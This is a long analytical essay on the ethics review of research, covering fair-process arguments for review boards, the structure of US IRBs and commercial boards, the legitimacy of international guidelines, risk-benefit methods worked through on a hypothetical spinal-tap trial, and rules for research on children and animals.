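Perhaps no source of authority can guarantee the right answer, and the best a board can do is decide fairly. Sheehan and colleagues defend ethics review on this basis. They were writing about social research, where the risks are often small and the case for review is hardest to make. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Asking questions about the world is part of a good human life, research is an organised form of it, and a society should care whether its members live well. Society therefore has a stake in research.
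2. Informed and fair-minded people can disagree about whether a particular project should go ahead.
3. Somebody has to settle the matter, and has to do so before the project starts.
4. When people reasonably disagree and someone must decide, a fair process makes the decision legitimate.
5. Society is therefore justified in having a fair process that decides in advance which projects may proceed.

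Sheehan and colleagues open with the appeal to a good life because the more obvious reasons for society to have a stake don't cover all research. Taxpayers have a claim on research they pay for, but charities and private donors pay for some of it. Public concern about stem cell research also continued after the United States withdrew public money from it. Protecting participants is a good reason for review only when the research puts them in enough danger. A democracy has a stake in research because it needs free enquiry, but that reason doesn't apply to societies that aren't democracies.

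Their own reason, by contrast, covers too much. Friendship is also part of a good life, and nobody thinks a committee should approve friendships. Sheehan and colleagues reply that research has a special standing because people take its findings seriously and base policies on them. They imagine a man who attends antenatal classes and writes about the experience. If he does so as an anthropologist, he has to follow his discipline's methods, and his work then counts as research and needs oversight. If he does so as a journalist, it doesn't count as research, though they leave open whether journalism should have its own oversight. But newspapers also change policy, and the women in the class might mind his presence equally in both cases. Sheehan and colleagues also accept that review is only one way for society to act on its stake in research. That stake gives society some say over research,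 but the case for a veto has to rest on the disagreement.

The disagreement itself is easy to believe in. A researcher may claim a right to proceed, a funder may see little benefit in the project, and an independent assessor may think its risks too high. Each of them has a relevant point, and none has to be ignorant or selfish. Norman Daniels and James Sabin faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they asked how American health insurers could fairly decide which treatments to pay for. Their answer was a model called accountability for reasonableness. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces it to their 1997 article on the limits of health care. Sheehan and colleagues adapt its four conditions to research:

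- **Publicity.** The public can find out what the board decided and why.
- **Relevance.** The board relies on evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- **Appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and the board can revise it in the light of new evidence.
- **Regulation.** Someone, inside or outside the system, makes sure that the process meets the other three conditions.

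Sheehan and colleagues define a "fair-minded" person by how they approach the disagreement rather than by whether they agree with the board. A fair-minded person accepts that others may reasonably disagree and tries to weigh their reasons impartially. Someone who thinks all social research is a waste of money fails this test, and so does a researcher who won't listen to any objection.

Under this model, some projects don't need full committee review. If one kind of study keeps raising the same issue, the board can replace full review with a short form about that issue. If an opportunity comes up somewhere remote and there is no time for a meeting, the board can appoint a deputy there who reports back. Boards also don't have to agree with one another. McGuinness thinks that inconsistent outcomes don't necessarily indicate failure and that procedural fairness matters most. This fits the argument,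 since two fair boards could reasonably disagree about the same study.

### Hammersley's reply

In *Response to Sheehan et al’s ‘In defence of governance’*, Hammersley accepts that people reasonably disagree about which studies should proceed. Critics of ethics committees had already cited this disagreement as a reason to doubt the committees' expertise, since it is hard to see what a committee is expert in if informed people can't agree on the answer. Hammersley asks what legitimacy a committee could have if it lacks the expertise its job requires.

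Hammersley also accepts that some method of deciding is needed, but says there are several. Researchers could make the best decision they can, and somebody could review it later if anyone complains. He says Sheehan and colleagues had not explained why a committee's decision in advance is better.

The objection about expertise is only partly right. A fair procedure does need some competence. Tossing a coin treats everyone equally, but nobody would want to approve drug trials that way, because the result doesn't depend on reasons. It therefore fails the relevance condition, as would a board whose members can't follow the application. But members need only enough competence to understand the reasons and weigh them honestly. Jurors in a fraud trial know less about accounting than the defendant, yet few people think the defendant should decide the verdict.

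The objection about timing is much stronger. Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan (2018) answered it in *Reasonable disagreement and the justification of pre-emptive ethics governance in social research*. They rightly take the core of the dispute to be whether their model is justified, and they address Hammersley's more specific concerns by working out what the model implies. But reasonable disagreement is not enough to justify deciding in advance, because a complaints system also settles disagreements. It lets the researcher proceed at first and hears the other side later. If the later hearing is impartial, it could meet all four conditions.

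A later hearing may be good enough if the harm is small, somebody can put it right, and the people harmed know about it and can complain. If a historian misquotes someone in an interview, the person can object and the historian can correct the text. The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study couldn't have complained about it, because nobody had told them they were in a study, and no later hearing could help those who died. Laboratory animals can't complain either.

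The argument for deciding in advance therefore depends on how serious the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether its victims could object. Sheehan and colleagues set harm aside because it could not justify review of all research, but the argument they were left with does not show why a committee should have to approve a harmless interview study beforehand. Adding harm back makes the case for advance review very strong for drug trials but rather weak for much of social research. This is close to Hammersley's view. In 2010 he wrote that few people would deny the need for close regulation of trials of new drugs, and in *Social research is being stymied by excessive ethical oversight* (2023) he still objected mainly to applying medicine's rules to projects that pose no risk to participants.

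### An ordinary American board

Even where review in advance is justified, this argument gives a particular board authority only if that board is fair. In the United States, the Common Rule lets universities and hospitals set up and fund their own boards and choose the members. Most members are typically employees who serve on the board alongside their main job. A board must have at least five members. At least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no other connection to the institution, personally or through close family, but the same person can meet both requirements.

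A board at its minimum size can therefore have four insiders and one outsider. A full meeting requires a majority of the members, including at least one non-scientist. If one of the insiders is a non-scientist, such as a lawyer or a chaplain, the board can lawfully approve a study without the outsider present. The rule bars members from reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest, except to give information, but it doesn't treat the institution's interest in winning grants as a conflict for everyone who works there.

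These boards do badly on publicity. A board that refuses a study must give the researcher its reasons in writing. It must also keep minutes that record the votes and the basis for any refusal or required change, and federal officials can inspect them. The rule does not require the board to publish any of this. The main exception is that researchers running federally supported clinical trials must post a consent form online, which shows what participants agreed to but not why the board thought the risk acceptable. The people at risk therefore have no general right to learn why a board approved a study.

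The relevance condition is harder to check, because outsiders rarely see a committee's reasons. Carreira reports that committees routinely make demands without giving an ethical or regulatory justification. *‘Text-work’ in ethics review* cites earlier research which found that reviewers draw on personal and professional experience when they decide, while their letters to researchers ask for particular wording or extra forms. If so, even a researcher who gets a letter may not learn the real reasons for the decision.

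An American researcher whose study a board has refused can respond in person or in writing, but the Common Rule does not provide for an appeal to anyone else who could approve the study. In Britain, a researcher can appeal against a health committee's refusal and have a different committee review the study. Both procedures are for researchers, so people who might be harmed by an approved study cannot use them. An American university can still block a study its board has approved, but a worried neighbour would have to persuade the university to do so.

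*Ethical Review of Animal Research and the Standards of Procedural Justice*, which assesses European animal ethics committees on matters such as their composition, fair hearings, appeals and transparency, concludes that fairness has to be balanced against efficacy. If every neighbour could appeal against every approval, a few determined opponents could block almost any project by delaying it. A right of appeal limited to serious risks to outsiders would be easier to defend.

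American boards do best on regulation. They must register with the government, and federal agencies can inspect them and act against those that break the rules. But the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2023 that the agencies inspected relatively few of the country's roughly 2,300 boards. The inspectors also enforce only the Common Rule and similar regulations, which don't require published reasons or an outside appeal, so a board could pass every inspection and still fall well short of the standard Sheehan and colleagues set.

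### Boards that sponsors pay

A drug manufacturer that wants to run a trial at forty hospitals can pay a commercial board to review it for all of them. According to the same 2023 report, these boards reviewed about half of the research on new drugs in 2021, up from about a quarter in 2012.

In some ways a commercial board is more independent than a university's. Its members don't work with the researchers, and their employer doesn't receive the grant. Its full-time staff may also have seen many more trials than a professor who attends one meeting a month. The law gives it the same authority as any other board. If only expertise and legal delegation mattered, it would be hard to object to commercial boards in particular.

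The problem is that the sponsor chooses the board. The board may collect its fee whether or not it approves the study, so refusing one study may not cost it anything at first. But the sponsor can take its other studies to a board that is quicker or easier to please. In 2002, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drug trials, considered requiring sponsors to tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in 2006.

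In 2009 the Government Accountability Office tested the ethics review system with a fake study. Its investigators invented a company and a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after operations to reduce scarring. Coast IRB, a commercial board in Colorado, approved the study unanimously, while two other boards rejected it. Coast shut down soon afterwards. The test shows that a sponsor could get a bad study approved by trying several boards. But two of the three boards made the right decision, and the investigators didn't run a comparable test on universities' boards, so we can't conclude that commercial boards are worse.

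The conflict of interest arises because sponsors choose and pay the boards, so it may be possible to remove it without abolishing the review companies. Sponsors could pay into a common fund, and a public agency could assign each study to a board. The companies would still be paid for reviews, but pleasing a sponsor would no longer bring them more work. University boards would remain harder to fix, because their members work for the university whose research they judge.

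### Who authorised the international guidelines?

Boards and regulators often look to international documents for their standards, which raises the same question of authority about the bodies that issue them. The best-known document is the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which the association's General Assembly adopts and amends. The association's members are mainly national associations of doctors. Another set of standards comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental body that, like the World Medical Association, was not chosen by any electorate to govern research. CIOMS has 40 member organisations, according to *Bibliometric analysis of publications that cited the CIOMS 2016 “International ethical guidelines”*.

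*Political legitimacy and research ethics* (2018) argues that discussions of research ethics guidelines often fail to separate whether the guidelines are justified from whether the bodies that issue them are legitimate. Suppose a researcher in Nairobi asks why an association of doctors' organisations gets to set the rules for a local trial. A defender might reply that the rules protect patients, which may be an excellent reason to have them but doesn't explain why this association may impose them. The paper finds the grounds for a strong case on legitimacy "sorely underdeveloped".

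It matters who had the authority to write an ethics guideline because guidelines differ in what they require. Bernabe, van Thiel and van Delden (2016), in *What do international ethics guidelines say*, extracted the requirements from five well-known guidelines and found that only 8.2% appeared in at least three. The guidelines may not contradict one another on the rest, because a document can omit a requirement without rejecting it. But a researcher who wants to know whether a requirement applies will often still have to decide which document to follow.

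In *Illegitimate authorship and flawed procedures*, Ehni and Wiesing (2019) defend the Declaration against the charges that the World Medical Association had no right to issue it and that the 2013 revision was not fair and democratic. They reject most of the arguments for both charges but concede some points and suggest improvements. The association held two periods of public comment on the 2024 revision, according to its *Recommendations of the WMA Workgroup on the Revision of the Declaration* (2024). *Health, human rights, and the conduct of clinical research within oppressed populations* describes CIOMS's method of adopting proposals as much less transparent than the association's, and reports that secret deliberations over the 1993 guidelines led some critics to suspect that researchers' interests had prevailed.

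Public comment makes a procedure fairer, but it doesn't let the public decide. The World Medical Association can read every comment and then do what it likes. This is a less serious defect in an adviser than it would be in a legislature. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that the Declaration does not provide a regulatory framework, so a country's own law usually has to give its principles legal force. Governments can also withdraw that force. For years the Food and Drug Administration required many foreign trials to comply with the Declaration if their sponsors wanted to use the results in American applications. In 2008 it replaced that requirement with another international standard, good clinical practice, and the association had no power to prevent it.

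## How does a review board decide whether a risk is proportionate?

Suppose a team in the United States wants to test a promising new drug for a brain disease on 300 adult volunteers, all of whom will take it. To measure how much of the drug reaches the brain, the team will also give each volunteer a spinal tap, in which a doctor draws fluid from the lower back through a needle. The tap won't benefit the volunteers' health. Assume it gives one person in ten a headache and seriously injures one in 10,000.

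If the trial is federally funded, the team needs a board's approval under the Common Rule, published in the eCFR as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The rule's central test is whether the risks to subjects are proportionate, meaning reasonable in relation to the benefits and knowledge the study may bring. But the rule first sorts studies by how much review they need, and the test doesn't apply to some of them.

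### How a study reaches the full board

The rule covers only research on human subjects, and it defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that tries a new handwashing routine just to improve its own wards is not doing research in this sense, but it is if it designs the trial to teach other hospitals something. The rule also excludes certain activities from the definition, including journalism, oral history and public health surveillance.

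A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator gathers information through direct contact or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A study can therefore affect people who are not its subjects. When a researcher uses medical records or tissue samples that no longer carry names, the patients usually don't count as subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) notes that some commentators doubt whether removing names still protects privacy, since AI and other new tools make it easier to identify the patients.

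A laboratory's neighbours don't count as human subjects under the Common Rule, since nobody is collecting information about them. A virologist who grows a dangerous strain in cell cultures might put a whole town at risk without having any human subjects. Laboratory safety rules may apply to that work, but the Common Rule does not require an institutional review board to review it.

The spinal tap trial is clearly research on human subjects. It could still be exempt from board review if it fell into one of eight categories, which include ordinary classroom research, taste tests of wholesome food, and surveys whose answers could not hurt anyone if they leaked. Another category covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as having adults play an online game or solve puzzles in a noisy room. These must be brief, harmless and painless, and the investigator must have "no reason to think the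 subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing".

That condition depends on what the investigator thinks, so it matters who decides that a study is exempt. The rule doesn't specify who decides for most of the categories. The federal Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the rule for health research, advises institutions not to leave the decision to investigators, because they have a conflict of interest. A sceptical board may still notice that an investigator has underestimated a risk in an application, but it never sees a study that the investigator has wrongly declared exempt, so nobody is likely to catch the mistake. In 2015 the government proposed an online tool that would have let investigators determine for themselves whether their studies were exempt, but it left the tool out of the final rule.

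Universities have filled the gap in their own ways. Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* lets the chair of a department's review committee decide alone or ask for a full departmental review. Studies with outside funding must go to the university's committee. The departmental chair is outside the project but may have worked with the applicant for years, so this review is probably better at catching carelessness than at preventing favouritism.

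More studies now depend on this decision. After the government revised the rule in 2017, the number of exempt studies rose by 259% and the number that needed continuing review by a board fell by 44%, by one count that Kusterbeck reports. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says it is considering wider exemptions for certain low-risk research and more flexible review of trivial changes to approved studies. As of early October 2026, HHS had not published the text of the new exemptions, according to Blizovsky (2026), in *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, an article in Hebrew. It was therefore unclear which studies would qualify and who would decide.

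A study that isn't exempt can get expedited review if it is a kind of research on a government list and poses no more than minimal risk. The board's chair or one experienced member can then review it alone. That reviewer can approve the study or require changes, but must refer it to a full meeting of the board if they think it should be refused. The rule also favours treating listed studies as minimal-risk, since a reviewer who thinks one is riskier has to record why. Letting one person approve a study seems reasonable if the worst likely harm is as minor as a bruise, provided that the reviewer has judged the risk correctly.

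All other studies go to a full meeting, where a majority of the members present must vote for approval. If three members of a five-member board attend, two votes are enough. The spinal tap trial would go to a full meeting because it tests a new drug and because the tap itself probably exceeds minimal risk.

### What counts as minimal risk

A study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it may cause is no more likely or severe than what is "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. An almost certain harm can still count as minimal risk if it is slight enough, like the sting of the needle in a blood test.

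The minimal-risk threshold affects whether subjects must consent to a study as well as how many people review it. A board can waive consent for a minimal-risk study if it also finds that the study would not be practicable without the waiver and that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. If a board sets the threshold too high, a study that poses more than minimal risk may therefore have fewer reviewers and go ahead without consent.

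The definition doesn't specify whose daily life it means. A firefighter's day is more dangerous than a librarian's, and a child with leukaemia may routinely have spinal taps. If the subjects' own lives set the standard, researchers could expose people to more danger because they already live with more of it, which seems unfair. The rule's separate section on research in prisons avoids this problem by referring to healthy persons.

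It also doesn't specify how much daily life to count. Roughly one American in 8,500 dies in traffic each year, but the risk on any single day is far smaller. The tap's 1-in-10,000 chance of serious injury is slightly below the yearly risk of dying in traffic and far above the risk of a routine check-up. Since the volunteers would face the whole risk in one morning, the check-up seems the fairer comparison.

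European law has a similar difficulty. *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation* (Różyńska, 2025) examines the limit on risk to people who cannot consent to a trial and would not directly benefit from it. The regulation compares the trial's risk with the standard treatment for the person's condition. This could mean that the trial may add only a little to the risk of that treatment, or that the trial's own risk must be small by comparison. On the second reading, patients whose standard treatment is dangerous could face much more risk for the sake of research.

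### What the board has to find

Before it approves a study, an American board must find that:

- the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects;
- the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of subjects is fair;
- the researchers will seek and document informed consent, unless the board has properly waived it;
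- where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring safety and protecting privacy.

The study must also include extra safeguards for subjects who are vulnerable to pressure, such as prisoners or people with impaired judgment. The board has to make all of these findings, so a very large benefit cannot make up for an unfair choice of subjects.

Minimising the risk can change a study a great deal before the board weighs the risk that remains. The board might ask whether a blood sample would answer the team's question about the drug, or whether all 300 volunteers need the tap, since 100 taps would be expected to cause 10 headaches instead of 30. If some of the patients are due to have a tap for diagnosis anyway, the rule requires researchers to use that procedure whenever appropriate, so the study might need only a little extra fluid. A badly designed study fails at this stage because it exposes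 people to risk without being able to answer its question.

If the team shows that it needs 300 taps, the board still has to judge whether the risk is reasonable. It counts only the risks and benefits that come from the research, not those of treatment the patients would have received anyway. The rule contains no formula for this judgment.

Segal and Wendler (2024) point out in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that research regulations around the world put no limit on the risks that consenting adults may take, yet most review committees regard some risks as too high. The most prominent defence of the committees' position is that very dangerous studies could damage public trust in research. Segal and Wendler object that this makes the problem depend on whether the public finds out and how it reacts. The defence doesn't explain why exposing a consenting adult to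 an extreme risk would be wrong in itself, which they think a justification should do.

### Effects that boards should ignore

Under the rule, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they consider. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. Suppose a sociologist interviews people who receive a welfare benefit and finds that it discourages them from working. If politicians respond by abolishing the benefit, the people interviewed may lose far more than they could have lost through the interview, but the board should not count that possible loss as a risk of the study.

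The exclusion makes sense because a board made up of doctors, a lawyer and a chaplain has no special ability to predict what a legislature will do with a finding. If the board could refuse a study because of how others might use the results, it could also refuse one because its members disliked the results.

But the exclusion makes the weighing lopsided. The board counts the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, and knowledge is often important because of what people will do with it. In reviewing a study of how influenza spreads between volunteers, the board could count the vaccines the study might lead to as a benefit without counting the help it might give to someone making a weapon as a risk.

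Research on large datasets raises similar problems. *Ethics review of big data research* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues, 2021) argues that ethics committees still concentrate on individual participants and do not consistently assess benefits and harms to society. Its example is software that can estimate people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The people whose photographs were used in the study may come to no harm, but others could suffer badly if a hostile government used the software on them. Many such projects never reach a board, and even if one did, an American board should not count that danger.

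The exclusion applies only to the use of the knowledge. If a volunteer in an influenza study infects a bus driver on the way home, the study has caused the harm. But the bus driver isn't a subject, and the rule's test of reasonable risk mentions only risks to subjects. The rule does require procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", which covers bystanders, but mainly after something has gone wrong. A board could still ask the research team how it will protect bystanders.

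### Judging each procedure separately

Most trials combine several procedures, and the Common Rule's general criteria don't specify whether to weigh them together or one at a time. If a board weighs them together, the benefit of a good enough drug could outweigh the harm of almost any dangerous and pointless procedure the team adds. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the steps of two well-known methods meant to prevent this.

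Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed component analysis, which a US national bioethics commission recommended in 2001. A board using it divides a study's procedures into therapeutic ones, which the researchers reasonably believe may benefit the participants directly, and non-therapeutic ones, which serve only the research. A therapeutic procedure must be consistent with competent care, and its risk must be reasonable relative to its potential benefit to the participants. There must also be clinical equipoise, which is honest disagreement among expert practitioners about which treatment is better. The risk of a non-therapeutic procedure must be as low as sound study design allows and reasonable relative to the knowledge it will produce. If the participants are vulnerable, that risk may be no more than slightly above minimal. A study passes only if every procedure in it meets the requirements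 for its category.

David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the net-risks test, which avoids this division. The board first minimises the risks, then asks whether each procedure's potential clinical benefit to participants makes up for its risks and burdens. Wendler's course slides for the NIH, the main US agency for medical research, list even waiting as a burden. Any risk that the benefit doesn't make up for is a net risk, which has to be sufficiently low and justified by the procedure's value to society. Finally, the board adds up the net risks of all the procedures and checks that the total isn't excessive.

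Wendler and Miller think the line between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures is unclear, and that drawing it can confuse committees or lead them to block valuable research with acceptable risks. For instance, an extra scan in a cancer trial may be there to collect data but may also catch a relapse early. The distinction also causes problems in cluster randomised trials, which assign whole groups, such as villages or hospitals, to different treatments. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* calls component analysis a systematic approach but finds it unclear how the method applies to these trials. The distinction generally works if each person receives the treatment individually, but it is harder to say whether a radio campaign that encourages a whole district to get tested for HIV is therapeutic for anyone in particular.

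*Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) replies that a good alternative to component analysis must protect subjects, allow research to proceed, explain how doctors may offer a trial to their own patients, deal with studies that mix different kinds of procedure, and set standards that committees can apply consistently. It concludes that the net-risks test does none of these. The criticism about mixed studies seems too harsh, since the test examines each procedure in turn.

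The objection about doctors is harder to answer. Under equipoise, a doctor who enrols a patient doesn't knowingly offer inferior treatment, because experts disagree about which treatment is better. But *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains that a procedure with any net risk is inappropriate in ordinary care, while research may include one if the net risk is low enough. A doctor who offers patients a trial with such a procedure is therefore suggesting something that would be wrong as ordinary treatment. Component analysis has a similar difficulty because it also permits procedures like the spinal tap for the sake of knowledge, so neither method lets a doctor who runs a trial act solely for the patient's good.

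Bernabe and colleagues object to both methods because they combine four tasks that risk specialists keep separate: describing what could happen, judging how much each outcome matters, finding ways to reduce the risks, and then deciding. A committee that does all four in one meeting of a few hours will probably do them hastily and by intuition. The job is harder when little is known about a treatment. In *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, a national survey of American review board chairs, no respondents thought early trials were easier to weigh than later ones.

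The paper recommends that the study's sponsor describe the risks, since it has the experts, and that the committee make its own evaluation and the final decision. This would save time, and a committee of volunteers can hardly investigate a drug's chemistry from scratch. But it leaves the committee dependent on the sponsor for its facts, which was one of the weaknesses of the 1969 panel on the Tuskegee study. One of the paper's four authors worked for the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and owned shares in it. That is a reason to have someone other than the sponsor check the description, though it doesn't refute the recommendation.

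### The trial with 300 spinal taps

With 300 volunteers, the expected number of headaches is 300 × 0.1 = 30, and the expected number of serious injuries is 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03. The second figure may be easier to understand as a probability. The chance that at least one volunteer is seriously injured is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^300, or about 3%.

Now suppose the drug is expected to save 40 of the volunteers from serious disability. If the board weighs the whole trial at once, preventing 40 disabilities easily outweighs the expected 30 headaches and 0.03 serious injuries. It would still outweigh the harm if the tap were a hundred times as dangerous, with three serious injuries expected, so the board would have little reason to worry about the tap.

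Crediting the tap with the drug's benefits is a mistake, because the volunteers could take the drug without the tap and would be better off. Component analysis treats the tap as non-therapeutic, so only the knowledge it yields can justify it. Under the net-risks test, the tap has no clinical benefit, so its entire risk is net risk. Under either method, the 40 disabilities the drug prevents cannot justify the headaches the tap causes.

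There may be an exception. According to Bernabe and colleagues, Annette Rid and Wendler expanded the net-risks test into seven steps in 2011, and one step is to check whether the potential benefits of other procedures justify a procedure's net risks. Such a justification is most plausible if the benefit depends on the risky procedure. For example, if nobody could run the trial safely without the taps, refusing them would also deprive the volunteers of the drug. But a team can easily claim that everything in its plan is essential, so the board should get a second opinion from someone who didn't design the trial.

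A board also needs to add up the net risks, because procedures that might each look acceptable alone may not be acceptable together. If the team wanted five research-only procedures, each with the same 1-in-10,000 chance of serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries would rise to 0.15, and the chance of at least one to about 14%.

The board still has to decide whether the knowledge is worth 30 headaches and a 3% chance that somebody gets badly hurt. If the drug fails, the taps could show whether too little of it reached the brain, and researchers might then try a higher dose instead of abandoning a useful treatment. A board could reasonably approve the taps for that purpose if the volunteers understand that the procedure won't help them. The same risks would seem much harder to justify if the team only wanted to store the fluid in case somebody found a use for it.

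### Research on children

An adult volunteer can decide that 30 headaches among 300 people is a risk worth sharing. A young child can't, so the American rules for HHS research limit what a board may approve even if the parents agree. The limits depend on the level of risk and on whether the child might benefit:

| Risk to the child | Further conditions | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal | None about the balance of risk and benefit beyond the general criteria | One parent may be enough |
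| More than minimal, from a procedure that may benefit the child directly | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the available alternatives | One parent may be enough |
| More than minimal, with no prospect of direct benefit | The risk is only a minor increase over minimal, the experience is similar to what the child would meet anyway, and the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Normally both parents |
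| Outside these limits | The study could help with a serious problem affecting children, and the HHS Secretary approves it | Normally both parents |

Researchers normally also need the agreement of any child old enough to give it, and a child's failure to object does not count as agreement. The board can waive this requirement if the study offers an important health benefit that the child can't get elsewhere.

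These limits apply to each "intervention or procedure", so for children the law already requires much of component analysis. If the 300 volunteers were children with the brain disease, the board would judge the drug under the second row of the table and the tap under the third. It would have to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious injury is a "minor increase" over minimal risk, and the regulation gives no figure. A local board could not approve the tap for healthy children if its risk was more than minimal, because they have no disorder or condition to study.

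*Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* acknowledges that committees need to estimate the size of a procedure's net risk as well as establish that there is one, and it calls for research into ways of making that estimate.

If a board thinks a study exceeds the limits but could help with a serious problem affecting children, it can refer the study to the Secretary. The Secretary must consult experts in fields such as medicine, law and ethics, and give the public a chance to comment. In 2004 a board at the National Institute of Mental Health referred a brain-scanning study that would give a single dose of a stimulant to children with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difficulty was that the children without the disorder would get no benefit. A federal panel recommended that the study proceed with changes.

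Referral gives the public a say that it doesn't get in an ordinary review, and it takes the hardest decisions away from the institution that wants to do the research. But it is too slow and laborious for everyday use, and its independence is limited because a political appointee makes the final decision, and that appointee's department may be paying for the study.

### Animals that cannot consent

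The team would probably have tested its drug on animals before giving it to anyone. A 2010 European Union directive requires an independent evaluation and official authorisation of every project that uses live vertebrates, or cephalopods such as octopuses. According to *Ethical Review of Animal Research and the Standards of Procedural Justice*, the evaluation has to consider the 3Rs. Replacement means using a method without animals wherever possible, reduction means using as few animals as the aim allows, and refinement means causing them as little suffering as possible. Researchers should also prefer species with less capacity to suffer.

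If the team wanted to use 60 mice, for instance, the evaluators might ask whether cell cultures could replace them, whether 40 mice would give a reliable answer, and whether better pain relief was available. This resembles the American requirement to minimise risks to human subjects. The directive then calls for a harm-benefit assessment, which weighs the animals' suffering against the expected benefits and how likely they are to be achieved.

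This second step differs greatly from the weighing in human research. The mice will probably gain nothing, so almost everything that happens to them is a net risk, and often a certain harm. A board may allow a child only a minor increase over minimal risk for the sake of other people, unless it refers the study upwards. But if the expected benefit is large enough, researchers may cause animals pain, and they usually kill them afterwards. The assessment is openly utilitarian. It lets a benefit to some make up for a serious harm to others, which the rules for children try to restrict.

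The directive forbids procedures that cause severe pain or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, although a member state can provisionally allow them for exceptional scientific reasons. The American rules set no such upper limit for consenting adults, presumably because they can refuse. Animals can't refuse and have no parent to do it for them, so their protection depends entirely on the limits and the committee.

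The committee may not be well placed to weigh harm against benefit. In Poland, an animal ethics committee has six researchers with experience of animal experiments, three researchers from the social sciences or humanities, and three people from animal protection organisations. *Ethical Review of Animal Research and the Standards of Procedural Justice* finds that committees composed like this tend to concentrate on whether a project is well designed. They spend less effort on whether its aim is worth the suffering, which the harm-benefit assessment was meant to determine. Researchers are better qualified to judge a project's design, but their expertise gives them no special authority on how much an animal's pain matters.

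### Risk and knowledge have no common unit

Careful review can show that a tap is unnecessary, that a smaller sample would be enough, or that a sponsor has used a drug's benefits to obscure the risks of a dangerous procedure. But when the remaining risks are necessary and the knowledge is worthwhile, the board has no common scale for comparing them.

Bernabe and colleagues suggest that committees at least write down how they weigh each consideration. In their invented example, a committee compares a new psychiatric drug with a standard one on points such as grave side effects, suicidal thoughts and dosage. It scores each drug on each point, multiplies the score by a weight for how much that point matters, and adds up the results. On the six points they list, the standard drug scores 296 and the new drug 276. Changing only the weight for secondary psychological problems, from 1 to 0.4, would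 put the new drug ahead by 252 to 248.

The scores show members exactly where they disagree, which is an improvement on a committee whose members each silently consult their own instincts. But someone still has to choose the weights, and a committee that wanted to include the value of new knowledge would have to choose a weight for that too.

The same difficulty arose on a much larger scale in the dispute over experiments that might make H5N1 bird influenza more dangerous. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, describe how an evaluation for the US government estimated the risks in numbers but could describe the benefits only in words. They call this an "apples-to-oranges" problem. They propose pricing the risk, either through a central assessment or by making researchers buy liability insurance, and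 adding that price to the cost of the research. Funders would then have to decide whether the work was worth its full cost, including the danger to the public.

This would let funders compare a dangerous project with a safer one and reward researchers who found a less dangerous method. But putting a price on a risk doesn't give anyone permission to impose it, and the price is hard to set when the worst outcome is a pandemic. The underlying question is when some people may be put at risk for the benefit of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes this as one of the more fundamental concerns in moral theory and says that philosophers have analysed it surprisingly little.

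Even with pricing, somebody also has to judge what the knowledge is worth. Suppose an insurer valued a serious injury at $5 million and a headache at $200. The risk from the 300 spinal taps would then be priced at $156,000, with $150,000 for the injuries and $6,000 for the headaches. The funder would still have to decide whether learning how much of the drug reaches the brain was worth that much.

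## Do review boards protect people, and what do they cost?

Two boards can read the same application and reach different decisions, partly because they have no common scale for weighing risk against knowledge. Boards may still protect people despite this, since they might all stop the dangerous studies and disagree only about borderline ones. But even if they protect participants, they could do more harm than good by delaying research that would save other people. There are many studies of disagreement between boards and some of delay, but hardly any evidence on whether review makes anyone safer.

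### How often boards disagree

Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 American review boards, 84% of those eligible, for *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004). They asked the chairs to sort hypothetical procedures, done on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research, into the risk levels that American rules use for children.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal | More than a minor increase |
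|---|---|---|---|
| One blood sample | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Drug dose with a 1-in-100,000 chance of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| Spinal tap without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% |

(Some chairs answered "don't know", so the rows don't add up to 100%.)

A local board can't approve a procedure in the last column unless it might benefit the child. About a quarter of the chairs put allergy skin tests there, while almost as many thought they posed only minimal risk. The chairs worried less about spinal taps for sick children who had already had many, and only 56% put those taps in the last column. Some chairs therefore seem to judge a risk partly by what the child is used to.

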